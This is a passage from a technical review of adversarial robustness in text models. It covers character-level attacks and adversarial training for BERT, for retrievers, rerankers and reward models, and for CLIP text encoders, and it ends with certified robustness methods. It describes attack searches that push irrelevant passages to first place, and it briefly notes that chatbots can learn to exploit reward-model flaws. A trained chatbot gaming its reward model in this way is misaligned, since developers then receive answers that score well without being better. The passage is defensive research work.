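Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that TextGrad training makes character-level robustness worse, because the attack success rate rose from 64.02% for the standard model to 67.34%. But this rise could be due to chance. The TextGrad figure has a spread of 4.87 points over five runs. If that spread is a standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 61% to 73%, which includes the standard model's 64%.

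Adversarial accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.4%, mostly because clean accuracy fell. Had the ASR stayed at 64.02%, the lower clean accuracy alone would have reduced adversarial accuracy to 29.1%. The changes in accuracy during training give the researchers' view some further support. With TextGrad, both clean accuracy and accuracy under character attack rose for about 400 steps and then declined, while accuracy under TextFooler kept improving. A safer conclusion is that TextGrad training eventually damages the classifier in general, including its accuracy on misspelt text.

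They also describe the effect of Charmer training on clean accuracy as minimal. But accuracy fell five points, and errors on clean reviews rose by roughly 70%, from 66 to about 112.

It is unclear how much of that increase the adversarial edits caused, because the baseline may not be a fair one. The standard model's figures have no spread, and its 92.43% and 95.16% are identical to those of the publicly available BERT that the researchers attacked elsewhere in the paper. They probably used that model unchanged. If so, it had a different training history from the other two, and some of the gap in clean accuracy could come from the single epoch or other settings. The paper lacks a control BERT trained for one epoch with the same settings and the same five starting points, but without the attack. If that model reached 91%, for example, the adversarial edits would account for about four points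 of the loss.

In the same experiment, 67% of the character attacks still succeeded against the TextGrad models, compared with 20% against the Charmer models. The length of training can't explain this difference of 47 percentage points, so the main result holds.

A more serious weakness is that Charmer supplied the edits for both training and testing, so the models may have learned to resist the edits that Charmer finds while remaining vulnerable to others. Charmer first selects the 20 places where an inserted space does the most damage, then looks for the best character to use there. If a model had learned to ignore stray spaces, the first step would be uninformative and Charmer would search in the wrong places. The ASR would then fall even if damaging edits remained elsewhere.

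At $k=1$ the question can be answered directly, because trying every possible single-character edit takes about eight seconds per review. Testing the roughly 760 reviews that a Charmer-trained model gets right would take less than two hours on the same hardware. The researchers ran this check on other classifiers in 2025 and found that Charmer missed almost nothing. But those classifiers read single characters and had not trained against Charmer, so the result may not hold for Charmer-trained models.

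The comparison favors Charmer training because the Charmer-trained models were tested against the attack they had trained on. The token-level test was stricter, since those models trained on TextGrad's edits and then faced TextFooler's. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, cite two papers from 2020 for the general pattern that adversarial training usually works well against the attack used in training and less well against others.

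The last conclusion is that character-level robustness conflicts less with clean accuracy than token-level robustness does. The drops of 5 and 11 points are consistent with this, but the two models were trained against very different amounts of change. Charmer could edit one character, while TextGrad's successful attacks on BERT changed an average of 22 characters per review. Training against a character attack of that size might also have lowered accuracy considerably.

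There is still good reason to believe the claim, because TextGrad often changes what a sentence means. Training on its edits teaches the model to give "it's a dangerous and often affecting travelling" nearly the same probabilities as the original, which has "charming" instead of "dangerous". The model therefore learns to pay less attention to the words that carry the opinion. Training on single misspellings is less likely to have this effect, since they rarely change the meaning.

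### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

One experiment on one dataset is a narrow basis for judging a method. The most useful recent evidence about transfer comes from outside classification. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained and attacked models that give a text a score instead of a label:

- a retriever the size of BERT, which finds passages relevant to a query among 8.8 million;
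- a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters, which sorts the retriever's best results again;
- a reward model with three billion parameters, which scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones.

Failure is clearly defined when a model outputs scores. An attack succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to first place, or if it makes an answer that people rejected outscore the one they chose. An irrelevant passage is still irrelevant when it is full of misspellings, so nobody has to decide whether the edited text has kept its sentiment.

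The character edits belong to a group the researchers call rudimentary manipulations, which insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words. Other attacks replace tokens using gradients, as HotFlip does, or replace words using a language model. The last group adds an unrelated sentence or the user's query without changing the existing text.

For training, Tamber and colleagues made one rudimentary manipulation to each text and penalized the model if the score went up. With $s(S)$ as the score of the original and $s(S')$ as that of the edited text, the penalty amounts to

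$$w\,\max\big(0,\ s(S')-s(S)\big)^2$$

It plays the same role as the second term in TRADES, with $w$ in place of $\beta$, but it ignores edits that lower the score, because they don't help an attacker who wants to promote a text. The researchers trained other models in the same way on gradient-guided token swaps and on inserted sentences. Another method shifts the embeddings slightly in the most damaging direction, without producing text. The researchers also trained on paraphrases, which helped little, and on a combination of all the methods except paraphrasing.

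The attacks were far heavier than any at $k=1$, running for up to 512 steps and scoring 256 candidate texts at each step. One passage about trees needed 407 manipulations to rank first for a query about caffeine, and by then its second half was gibberish. Most attacks of this size succeed eventually, so the number of steps is more informative than the success rate. Tamber and colleagues count each failure as 512 steps, which keeps the difficult texts in the average.

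The table shows the effect of training on rudimentary manipulations at medium strength. The first three rows give the average number of steps before and after training, so higher is better. The last row gives the share of insertions that raised a text's score, so lower is better.

| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary manipulations | 62.7 → 161 | 122 → 270 | 97.9 → 256 |
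| Gradient-guided token swaps | 16.2 → 20.3 | 61.8 → 106 | 93.8 → 176 |
| Word swaps from a language model | 33.9 → 38.5 | 87.6 → 115 | 48.6 → 71.4 |
| Inserted sentence | 31.2% → 29.5% | 21.1% → 23.0% | 2.3% → 1.8% |

Fooling the trained models took more than twice as many rudimentary manipulations. Some of this robustness carried over to other ways of replacing words and tokens, though very little for the retriever. Almost none carried over to inserted sentences, against which the reranker became slightly less robust. Training on inserted sentences cut the reranker's failures on such sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%, but made it slightly easier to fool with rudimentary manipulations (112 steps instead of 122). The combined training did well against both kinds of attack on all three models, much as Belinkov and Bisk found with mixtures of noise.

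Training on rudimentary manipulations barely changed average performance on ordinary benchmarks, which rose from 57.0 to 57.4 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.1 for the reranker, and fell from 63.3 to 63.0 for the reward model. BERT, by contrast, lost five points. The gentler training may partly explain the difference, since it made one quick manipulation per text instead of searching thousands for the worst. The choice of settings also contributed, because Tamber and colleagues chose the medium strength to minimize the loss on clean text. With stronger training, attacks on the reranker and the reward model succeeded about 30% of the time instead of 94% and 93%, and the models' benchmark scores still held up.

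Using a larger model did not remove the need for adversarial training. Among three reward models from another developer, the one with three billion parameters withstood an average of 347 steps of simple manipulation, compared with 198 for the one-billion-parameter model and 215 for the eight-billion-parameter model.

Reward models also face attacks that no researcher designed, because a chatbot trained to earn high scores can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with an ordinary eight-billion-parameter reward model and with versions that had received the combined training. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the answers from chatbots trained with the combined-training versions about 46% of the time and those from chatbots trained with the ordinary model 39% to 43% of the time, with ties making up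 the rest. The improvement is modest and can't be credited to character edits alone, but it does show robustness to an unfamiliar kind of attack.

### A weak attack makes training look better

Tamber and colleagues also show that a test can easily exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training. They used two searches to attack the same two retrievers, one with no adversarial training and one trained on rudimentary manipulations at high strength.

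| Search | Texts scored, at most | ASR without training | ASR with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 steps, 64 candidates each | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 512 steps, 256 candidates each | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Adversarial training prevented 87% of successful attacks when measured with the weaker search, but only 22% with the stronger one. Testing with the weaker search alone would have made the problem look nearly solved.

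The small computational budget, which the researchers blame, is only part of the explanation, because the stronger search also made up to four times as many manipulations. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of extra computation and extra edits. A cleaner test would fix the number of edits and vary the number of candidates. Either way, training may only delay an attacker, and stopping a test early makes delay look the same as prevention.

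Charmer training was tested at the smallest possible budget, one character edit, so its 44-point improvement may be smaller at larger budgets. The standard BERT lost nearly all its accuracy by the second or third edit, and the trained one may lose it by the fourth.

### What carries over to other edits

A classifier that resists any one edit to a review ($k=1$) can still fail after two ($k=2$), because the second edit starts from a text that the attacker has already damaged. The results for scoring models are still encouraging, since training on one manipulation per text more than doubled the number of manipulations an attacker needed. The 2024 experiment on classifiers did not go beyond one edit. *Robustness in Both Domains* later tested larger budgets on image-text models, and a separate line of research trains classifiers to make their robustness easier to prove.

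Robustness from training against Charmer is likely to transfer to other character attacks at $k=1$, where every attack chooses from the same set of edits. If Charmer finds nearly every successful edit, DeepWordBug or the attack of Pruthi and colleagues can't do much better with one edit of the permitted kinds. This argument doesn't apply to characters outside the alphabet. The 55 characters in SST-2 used for training don't include the Cyrillic "а", for example, and these experiments didn't test it.

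Classifiers seem to need separate training to resist token-level attacks. TextFooler succeeded on 95% of reviews with or without Charmer training. At such a high level, the success rate is a coarse measure of robustness, and it would not show whether TextFooler had to replace more words than before. The partial transfer to word swaps in the scoring models is weaker evidence of a general effect than it appears, because those models were trained on word-level manipulations as well as character edits.

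The case for adversarial training is weak when typos are accidental. A single typo made from permitted characters is one of the edits Charmer could make, so a model that classifies a review correctly under all those edits also does so under the typo. But ordinary BERT already handles most single typos. In the *Adv-BERT* experiment, one typo in a random word reduced its accuracy from 92.9% to 86.1%. The Charmer-trained model scores 87.2% with no typos. Even if typos never affected it, it would be only about one point more accurate than ordinary BERT on reviews with one typo, and about six points less accurate on correctly spelled reviews. The figures come from different BERT models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a service whose users make only accidental typos should train on random typos instead.

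Training on Charmer's edits and training on random misspellings might compare differently when each review contains several typos. Charmer most often inserts brackets, question marks and dollar signs, while people more often drop a letter or hit the wrong key. Testing both kinds of trained model on real misspellings, with the same number of edits in training, would show which training helps more.

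## Robust text encoders for image-text models

A text encoder turns text into an embedding that other programs can use for many tasks. Making the encoder robust could therefore protect all of those tasks, whereas adversarial training on film reviews produces a classifier that is robust for only one. *Robustness in Both Domains* tests this idea on CLIP, the image-text model that lost nearly all its accuracy on news items after four edits.

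### One space for pictures and captions

CLIP consists of two networks: an image encoder $g$ and a text encoder $f$. Both produce embeddings of the same length. A program measures how closely two embeddings $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction with the cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles.

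Training uses batches of $N$ pictures with their captions. As *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains, the loss is the average of a text half and an image half. For caption $S_i$ with picture $x_i$, the text half is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(S_i),\,g(x_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(S_i),\,g(x_j))/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling factor. This is the log-loss again, with the $N$ pictures as the classes and the caption's own picture as the correct answer. The image half does the same for each picture, with the captions as the classes. Training therefore moves matching pictures and captions together and the others apart.

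To classify a picture, a program embeds one caption per class, such as "a photo of a goat", and chooses the caption whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. A search program embeds the user's query and ranks pictures by their similarity to it. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder's output to guide the image it produces.

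A misspelling that moves the text embedding can harm classification, search and image generation. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and could be drawn as an arrow on a page. The picture for "World" points at 20°, the picture for "Sci/Tech" at 70°, and a news item at 40°. The item's cosine similarity is 0.94 to "World" and 0.87 to "Sci/Tech". If an edit turns the item's arrow to 50°, the two similarities swap and the label changes to "Sci/Tech". In a search, the same turn could put the wrong picture first. An image generator would be guided toward a different picture.

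### Keeping the embedding in place

The training method in *Robustness in Both Domains* is called LEAF, for "Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning". It starts with a copy of CLIP's text encoder and adjusts the copy's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{S'_i}\ \big\|f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i)-f_\theta(S'_i)\big\|_2^2$$

where $S'_i$ is any permitted edit of caption $S_i$. The attack looks for the edit that moves the embedding furthest from where the original encoder put the clean caption, and training pulls it back.

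The target comes from the original encoder, which stays fixed. Without a fixed target, the new encoder would be compared only with itself and could reach a loss of zero by giving every caption the same embedding. Using the original encoder's embeddings as targets also means that training needs no labels or images. If the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, the new encoder can replace the old one in a search program or an image generator without retraining the rest of the system.

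LEAF takes its objective from FARE, a 2024 method that trains CLIP's image encoder to withstand very slight pixel changes. The researchers combined the two methods in most of their tests, training each encoder separately.

### A search of fixed size

Charmer is awkward to use in training because the number of texts it tries depends on the length of the caption. LEAF's attack tries the same number, $\rho$, for every caption:

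1. Pick $\rho$ places at random, put a space in each in turn, and keep the place where the space moves the embedding furthest.
2. Pick $\rho$ characters at random, try each of them in that place, and keep the most damaging one.

With $\rho=50$ and batches of 128 captions, the encoder processes 6,400 edited captions at once in both the first and second steps. With $\rho=1$, there is only one candidate at each step, so the attack makes a random edit.

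A search this small often misses the worst edit. A 50-character caption has 101 places for an edit, and 50 random draws have a 39% chance of including any particular place. However, the attack draws new places and characters each time it returns to a caption, so the encoder trains on many different edits.

The researchers compared this attack with Charmer by training ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, for one epoch with each. They ran each training from three random starting points and tested the resulting models with Charmer on AG-News at $k=1$. Charmer-20 is ordinary Charmer, and Charmer-1 is Charmer-Fast.

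| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer-20 | 76.70% | 60.17% | 118.19 |
| Charmer-1 | 76.37% | 60.20% | 15.17 |
| LEAF, $\rho=50$ | 76.63% | 59.80% | 3.23 |
| LEAF, $\rho=20$ | 76.87% | 58.30% | 1.83 |

LEAF with $\rho=50$ was about 37 times as fast as Charmer-20. Its adversarial accuracy was 0.37 points lower, about as much as the results varied between starting points. Charmer-1 also did as well as Charmer-20, so a more thorough search had no measurable benefit here. The attacks were about equally good for training, but the comparison doesn't show how much any of them helped because it leaves out the untrained ViT-B/32.

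The time saved makes longer training practical. The main LEAF models trained for 30 epochs on 80,000 captions, a total of 18,750 batches. At the speeds in the table, the attack alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF and 26 days with Charmer-20. Both would likely take longer on the main models, which are larger than ViT-B/32.

### News items after training

The main test used CLIP ViT-L/14 with a FARE image encoder. LEAF training raised the model's adversarial accuracy on AG-News at $k=1$ from 44.5% to 63.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.0%. Charmer's attack success rate (ASR) on correctly classified items dropped from 43% to 19%.

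The improvement doesn't depend on the FARE image encoder. With CLIP's own image encoder, adversarial accuracy rose from 44.7% to 60.1%. Larger models improved by similar amounts but ended lower. With FARE image encoders, ViT-H/14 rose from 37.5% to 53.3% and ViT-g/14 from 32.9% to 46.3%. (A robust text encoder gives no protection against altered pictures. Without FARE, tiny pixel changes still reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, to zero.)

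The researchers trained ViT-L/14 on single edits only but tested it with up to five. The version trained with LEAF kept the highest accuracy at every budget, whereas the versions without LEAF were close to zero from four edits onwards. For CLIP, training at $k=1$ can therefore help against larger budgets, which the BERT experiment had left unresolved.

LEAF training still leaves models vulnerable on film reviews. On SST-2, LEAF training with a FARE image encoder raised adversarial accuracy at $k=1$ from 6.8% to 23.2%, with clean accuracy at about 72%. Charmer therefore still succeeded on two-thirds of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. The BERT model trained against Charmer had an adversarial accuracy of 69.5% in the corresponding test. CLIP is weak at classifying film reviews even without edits, and anyone who only needs to classify reviews would do better to train BERT.

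### Random edits, searched edits and the loss on ImageNet

To measure how much of the gain comes from searching for damaging edits, the researchers trained ViT-L/14 with different values of $\rho$, with and without the no-new-word rule. All models in the following table have a FARE image encoder, and the last column gives adversarial accuracy at $k=1$.

| No-new-word rule | $\rho$ | ImageNet, clean | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
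|---|---|---|---|---|
| No LEAF training | – | 74.7% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Off | 1 | 74.7% | 78.7% | 57.6% |
| Off | 10 | 70.1% | 78.6% | 64.8% |
| Off | 50 | 65.5% | 78.2% | 66.3% |
| On | 1 | 74.7% | 78.2% | 54.4% |
| On | 10 | 74.8% | 78.3% | 59.9% |
| On | 50 | 72.6% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

With the rule on, random edits ($\rho=1$) added 9.9 points and the strongest search ($\rho=50$) added 18.7, so just over half the gain required no search. The 9.9 points understate the effect of random edits because the program restores the caption when the rule rejects an edit, so at $\rho=1$ the encoder often trains on an unedited caption. With the rule off, random edits added 13.1 points.

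That is more than one would expect if a model could resist only the damaging edits it saw in training. Learning to keep the embedding stable under one misspelling seems to help with many others. Searching for damaging edits still adds a good deal of robustness, but the result suggests that not all of an adversarially trained model's robustness comes from the search.

The rule makes its largest difference on ImageNet. Without it, the strongest search reduced clean accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5%, a loss of 9.2 points, compared with 2.1 points when the rule was applied. The training objective causes this loss. If the attack changes "bear" to "beer", training moves the embedding of "beer" towards the one for "bear", although the two captions describe different pictures. Over thousands of captions, such edits pull the embeddings of similarly spelled words together. This lowers accuracy on ImageNet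 because the model has to distinguish 1,000 short captions that differ only in the class name.

The researchers checked this explanation by embedding captions for ten ImageNet classes. As $\rho$ and $k$ increased in training without the rule, these embeddings moved closer together. The table is also consistent with the explanation. Random edits rarely produce another English word, and they did not reduce ImageNet accuracy. A larger search is more likely to find edits that do produce another word, which tend to move the embedding a long way, and the loss in accuracy grows with $\rho$. Training with two edits per caption and no rule reduced ImageNet accuracy to 53.3%.

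Accuracy on clean news items barely changed, probably because a whole news item contains plenty of evidence for choosing among four classes. Training without the rule gave higher accuracy under attack on AG-News (66.3% against 63.2%). But that test also allowed edits that create new words, so some of the gain may come from the model ignoring real differences between words.

The researchers chose $\rho=50$ with the rule for their final models. For many uses, $\rho=10$ looks like the better choice because it gained 15.4 of the 18.7 points with no loss on ImageNet. Each row appears to come from a single training run, though, so differences of a point or less mean little.

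### Image search

The researchers repeated their image-search test with the robust models. The captions come from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. One of the three target texts was "This is an image of a pyramid". The table shows how often the right picture ranked first, averaged over the three targets. Each cell gives the figure for the original model, followed by the figure for the model with robust text and image encoders.

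| Model | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 49.11% → 48.71% | 37.31% → 45.06% | 30.66% → 40.22% |
| ViT-H/14 | 58.64% → 56.80% | 47.81% → 52.97% | 39.26% → 49.31% |
| ViT-g/14 | 60.64% → 55.98% | 47.93% → 52.30% | 37.51% → 48.71% |

For ViT-L/14, robust training recovered about half of the performance lost to two edits and lowered performance on clean queries by less than half a point. Much of the recovery again came from random edits. A version trained with $\rho=1$ averaged 36.3% after two edits and did slightly better than the original model on clean queries.

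ViT-g/14 lost much more, almost five points on clean queries. Most of that loss probably comes from its image encoder. On ImageNet, replacing only the image encoder lowered this model's accuracy by 4.0 points, and replacing only the text encoder lowered it by 1.5. The researchers trained this image encoder with smaller batches than the one for ViT-H/14 and suggest that this may explain its lower accuracy on ImageNet. The robust ViT-g/14 finds the right picture more often overall than the original only if attackers make single edits to more than half of the queries, or double edits to more than 29%. For ViT-L/14, about 5% is enough in either case. Anyone worried only about misspelt queries could keep the original image encoder and replace just the text encoder.

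### Image generation

An attacker can mislead an image generator without running it. The researchers used Charmer to find edits that moved the text embedding as far as possible from the original, again under the no-new-word rule, and only then generated the pictures. In one test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 received a caption about a "griezly bear" with "g?rass" in the background and drew a footballer, possibly because the misspelling resembles the name of the French footballer Antoine Griezmann. With the LEAF encoder, two edits chosen against that encoder left the picture closer to the caption's subject.

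SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, has two text encoders, and the researchers replaced both. They scored each picture with CLIPScore, which uses a separate CLIP model to measure how well the picture matches the original caption. The table gives averages for MS-COCO. "Similarity" is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited captions.

| Edits | CLIPScore, original | CLIPScore, LEAF | Similarity, original | Similarity, LEAF |
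|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9 | 31.8 | – | – |
| 1 | 28.3 | 29.4 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 24.7 | 27.1 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 24.7 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

With the LEAF encoders, images were almost as good as with the original encoders on clean captions and better at every number of edits. The embeddings improved more than the images did. Three edits moved the LEAF embeddings about as far as one edit moved the originals, but the images after three edits were only as good as the original SDXL's after two. One likely reason is that Stable Diffusion uses the encoder's output for every token, while LEAF's objective controls only the embedding of the whole caption.

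The benefit was also smaller on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. After one edit, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 30.7 with its original encoder and 30.4 with LEAF's. LEAF's encoder scored higher only after two edits (28.4 against 27.7).

Natural changes to a prompt do much less harm than adversarially chosen ones. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that various natural edits to image descriptions changed CLIPScore only slightly on average.

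LEAF training also unintentionally made it easier to reconstruct a caption from its embedding. The researchers started from random tokens and adjusted them until their embedding matched that of a hidden caption. This recovered 46% of the caption's words for the robust ViT-L/14, compared with 34% for the original, though usually in the wrong order. They count easier reconstruction as a gain in interpretability, but it would be a drawback for anyone who stores embeddings instead of texts for privacy.

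### Attacks outside the tests

Nearly all the accuracy figures for LEAF come from attacks with Charmer, which LEAF's training attack closely resembles. As with the Charmer-trained BERT, training may therefore have defeated only one kind of search. The researchers also tried every possible single edit on 100 news items and recorded the largest shift of the embedding. LEAF training reduced that shift too, so the encoder is steadier at $k=1$. However, this check measured embedding distances, not whether predicted labels changed, and it did not cover the worst pair of edits.

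Larger models also remain harder to protect, as measured by how far edits move their embeddings. Charmer's edits moved the embeddings of ViT-L/14 by an average squared distance of 82.6 before LEAF training and 41.7 after it, a reduction of about half. For the larger ViT-g/14, the distance fell from 175.0 to 121.6, a reduction of about 30%.

The researchers also acknowledge that they trained and attacked the two encoders separately, so an attacker who alters a picture and its caption together might do more damage than either attack alone. They also acknowledge that they ran no token-level attacks. Training BERT against Charmer had no measurable effect on TextFooler's success rate, so there is little reason to expect LEAF to protect against synonym substitutions.

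### Ordinary mistakes in video search

In an independent test, *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) used seven models to rank about a million video frames for each of 190 queries from a video-search competition. They then altered the queries with typos, different capitalization, punctuation, reordered words and paraphrases, some of which search users introduce by accident, and measured how much the rankings changed. One of the models was LEAF's ViT-H/14, identifiable by its name, which records the training settings in the same way as the names of the released LEAF models.

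LEAF's model was among the most stable, particularly under typos and changes to capitalization or punctuation. Its robustness therefore extends beyond the odd symbols that Charmer inserts, which Tran and Rossetto consider untypical of real queries. Another model, which uses Llama 3 8B as its text encoder, did about as well. A stronger language model may therefore be an alternative to adversarial training, at least for accidental mistakes. Paraphrases and shortened queries still affected both models.

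The test also points to a limit in LEAF's objective. Tran and Rossetto divided the change in the ranking by the distance the query's embedding had moved. This ratio was highest for trivial edits, such as adding a full stop. Among a million frames, many are almost equally similar to a query, so a tiny shift in the query's embedding can reorder them. Keeping the embedding close to its original position makes large errors less likely but can't guarantee the same ranking.

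### Chatbots that accept pictures

Chatbots that accept pictures have undergone less demanding tests, mostly with random edits. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) added, deleted, repeated or reordered characters in 1,000 exam questions with pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) changed more than 30% of its answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed the fewest of the models tested. Some changed answers may be corrections, so these figures are not error rates. They also can't be compared with results at $k=1$, because the researchers set the amount of noise as a share of the characters.

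An image-text model can also read text directly from a picture, which avoids using a text tokenizer that often splits misspelt words into misleading pieces. In *See the Text* (2025), however, this only slightly improved a small Qwen model's ability to unscramble words. The model solved 10.9% of 3,200 puzzles given as text and 11.9% given as pictures. Extra training for reading text as pictures raised this to 12.5%.

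*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) shows that tolerance of misspellings isn't always desirable. It tested how accurately 15 systems copied text from pictures in which some words had altered characters. Traditional text-recognition programs never replaced an altered word with the correct one, and their error rates rose by at most 0.72 percentage points. Most of the image-text models "corrected" a substantial share of the altered words. Such corrections would help a model classify a misspelt review, but they are errors when a program has to copy a serial number or quote a document exactly.

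## Proofs that no edit within the budget changes the label

A failed attack proves very little about a classifier's robustness, because a better attack might find an edit that changes the label and that the first one didn't try. A proof covers every edit within the budget, including those that no existing attack would find.

Verified accuracy is the share of texts for which a method proves that no permitted edit changes the correct label. A text with a valid proof is robust, and a robust text survives every attack, so

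$$\text{verified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{adversarial accuracy}$$

Texts that have no proof but also survive the attack are undecided. They may be robust texts that the proof method can't handle, or vulnerable texts that the attack failed to crack. (The inequality also helps to catch programming errors. If an attack succeeds on a text that has a proof, one of the two programs is wrong.)

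Exhaustive search is the simplest proof, but it is rarely practical beyond $k=1$. Other methods try to cover all the edited texts at once by reasoning about the network's calculations.

### Tracking the range of every value

Interval bound propagation computes a range, instead of a single value, for each number inside the network. Suppose a network computes $2a-3b+1$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $b$ between 0.2 and 0.5. The result ranges from −0.5 (when $a=0$ and $b=0.5$) to 2.4 (when $a=1$ and $b=0.2$). If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the range becomes 0 to 2.4. The method repeats this through every layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, the label can't change.

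The ranges are often wider than necessary because the method does not track how values depend on each other. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, the method gives $a-a$ a range of −1 to 1, although $a-a$ is always zero.

Replacements suit this method because they don't change the text's length, so each position has its own range. But if an attacker may replace any character with any other, each range must cover the whole alphabet. The ranges can't encode a limit of one changed position, so together they cover every text of that length, and no proof is possible. Some researchers avoid this by allowing each word only a few synonyms, which keeps the ranges narrow.

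The 2019 project that allowed only nearby-key replacements ran every version of a text with one replacement through the early layers, up to the point where the network combines all the positions, and computed the range of each value there. For larger budgets, it widened the ranges in proportion to the number of replacements allowed.

Insertions and deletions are harder because they shift later characters and change the text's length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the 2019 method to them at $k=1$, but widening the ranges for larger budgets no longer worked. Even at $k=1$, the adapted method has little use because it runs every edited text through most of the network and took slightly longer than exhaustive search, which gives the exact answer.

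### LipsLev: limiting the damage per edit

In 2025, the same researchers introduced LipsLev, which needs only one run of the classifier per text. It relies on a number $G$ that limits how much a single edit can change the score margin. Let $m(S)=f(S)_y-f(S)_{\hat y}$ be the lead of the correct class $y$ over a wrong class $\hat y$. For any two texts, $G$ must satisfy

$$|m(S)-m(S')|\;\le\;G\cdot d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')$$

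Mathematicians call such a number a Lipschitz constant, which gives the method the first half of its name.

Suppose the margin is 2.4 and $G=1$. One edit leaves a margin of at least 1.4, and two edits leave at least 0.4. Three edits could bring it down to −0.6, so the proof covers two edits. In general, the certified radius is the margin divided by $G$, rounded down:

$$k^\star=\left\lfloor\frac{m(S)}{G}\right\rfloor$$

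With more than two classes, the program calculates this for each wrong class and takes the smallest result.

The formula overstates the radius by one when the ratio is a whole number. With a margin of exactly 2 and $G=1$, it gives a radius of 2, but two edits could reduce the margin to zero. A tie doesn't count as robust, so only one edit is safe. Rounding the ratio up and subtracting one would fix this, though computed margins are very rarely whole numbers.

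### Where the limit comes from

LipsLev works on a simple convolutional network that reads text character by character:

1. The network looks up an embedding of 150 numbers for each character.
2. A window slides along the text, five characters wide for SST-2 and ten for the other datasets. At each position, the network multiplies the embeddings in the window by its weights to get 100 numbers, then sets any negative ones to zero.
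3. It adds up the results from all positions.
4. It multiplies the total by a list of weights for each class to get the scores.

To follow an edit through these steps, the researchers used the ERP distance, a measure from 2004 that works for sequences of vectors as well as characters. It is the smallest total over all ways of turning one sequence into another, where inserting or deleting a vector adds its length and replacing a vector adds the distance between the old one and the new one. For example, with single numbers as the vectors, the distance between (5, 2, 7) and (5, 7) is 2, because deleting the 2 is enough. A comparison by position would match the 2 with the 7 and greatly exaggerate the difference. When characters are coded so that every insertion, deletion or replacement counts as one, the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

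Each layer can stretch this distance by at most a certain factor, and multiplying the factors gives $G$:

$$G=M(E)\cdot\prod_{l}M(K^{(l)})\cdot\lVert w_y-w_{\hat y}\rVert$$

$M(E)$ is the furthest that one edit can move the sequence of embeddings. It equals the length of the longest embedding (for an insertion or deletion) or the largest distance between two embeddings (for a replacement), whichever is greater.

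$M(K^{(l)})$ is the factor for convolutional layer $l$. A character can appear in each of the window's $q$ places as the window slides past, and each place has its own table of weights, $K_j$. If $\lVert K_j\rVert$ is the most that this table can stretch a vector, the factor is

$$M(K)=\sum_{j=1}^{q}\lVert K_j\rVert$$

Neither setting negative numbers to zero nor adding up the positions can increase the distance. The last factor, the length of the difference between the two classes' weights, $w_y$ and $w_{\hat y}$, limits how much a change in the total can alter the margin.

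With factors of 2, 3 and 0.5, for example, $G$ is 3, so a margin of 2.4 is too small to certify even one edit. LipsLev divides each layer by its own factor throughout training, which keeps $G$ at most 1. Training then has to find weights that separate the classes well despite this limit. Shrinking the scores of a finished classifier wouldn't help, because the margin would shrink by the same factor as $G$.

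### How tight the proofs are

The following results are averages over three AG-News classifiers, each tested on 1,000 items. Their clean accuracy is 74.80%. These classifiers measure vectors with the Euclidean norm ($p=2$ in the paper), while other versions use different norms.

| | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.01 |
| Verified by interval bound propagation | 29.10% | not possible | 31.5 |
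| Robust, by exhaustive search | 62.07% | too slow to finish | 29.1 |
| Correct after Charmer's attack | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7.3 |

Charmer's greedy search was almost exact at $k=1$, but LipsLev's proofs were much looser. They left 23% of the items undecided, and exhaustive search showed that nearly all of those were robust. The attack therefore gave a far better estimate of robust accuracy than the proofs did.

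At $k=2$, the true figure is between 13.93% and 46.47%, probably closer to the upper end unless Charmer missed many damaging pairs of edits.

LipsLev's limit is loose because it is calculated for the worst case, in which the attacker makes the most disruptive edit in the alphabet, the effects in all the windows add up, and the whole change favors the wrong class. Real edits rarely meet all three conditions at once.

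Large margins make up for a loose limit. On a dataset of long news articles labeled for reliability, exhaustive search took 16 minutes per article and found that 92.00% were robust at $k=1$. LipsLev verified 91.33% of the same articles. That test had only 50 articles, but in a larger one with 1,000, LipsLev verified 88.93% at $k=1$ and 75.97% at $k=2$. It could still verify 4.27% at $k=10$. (These figures come from a version of the classifier with a different measure of vector length.)

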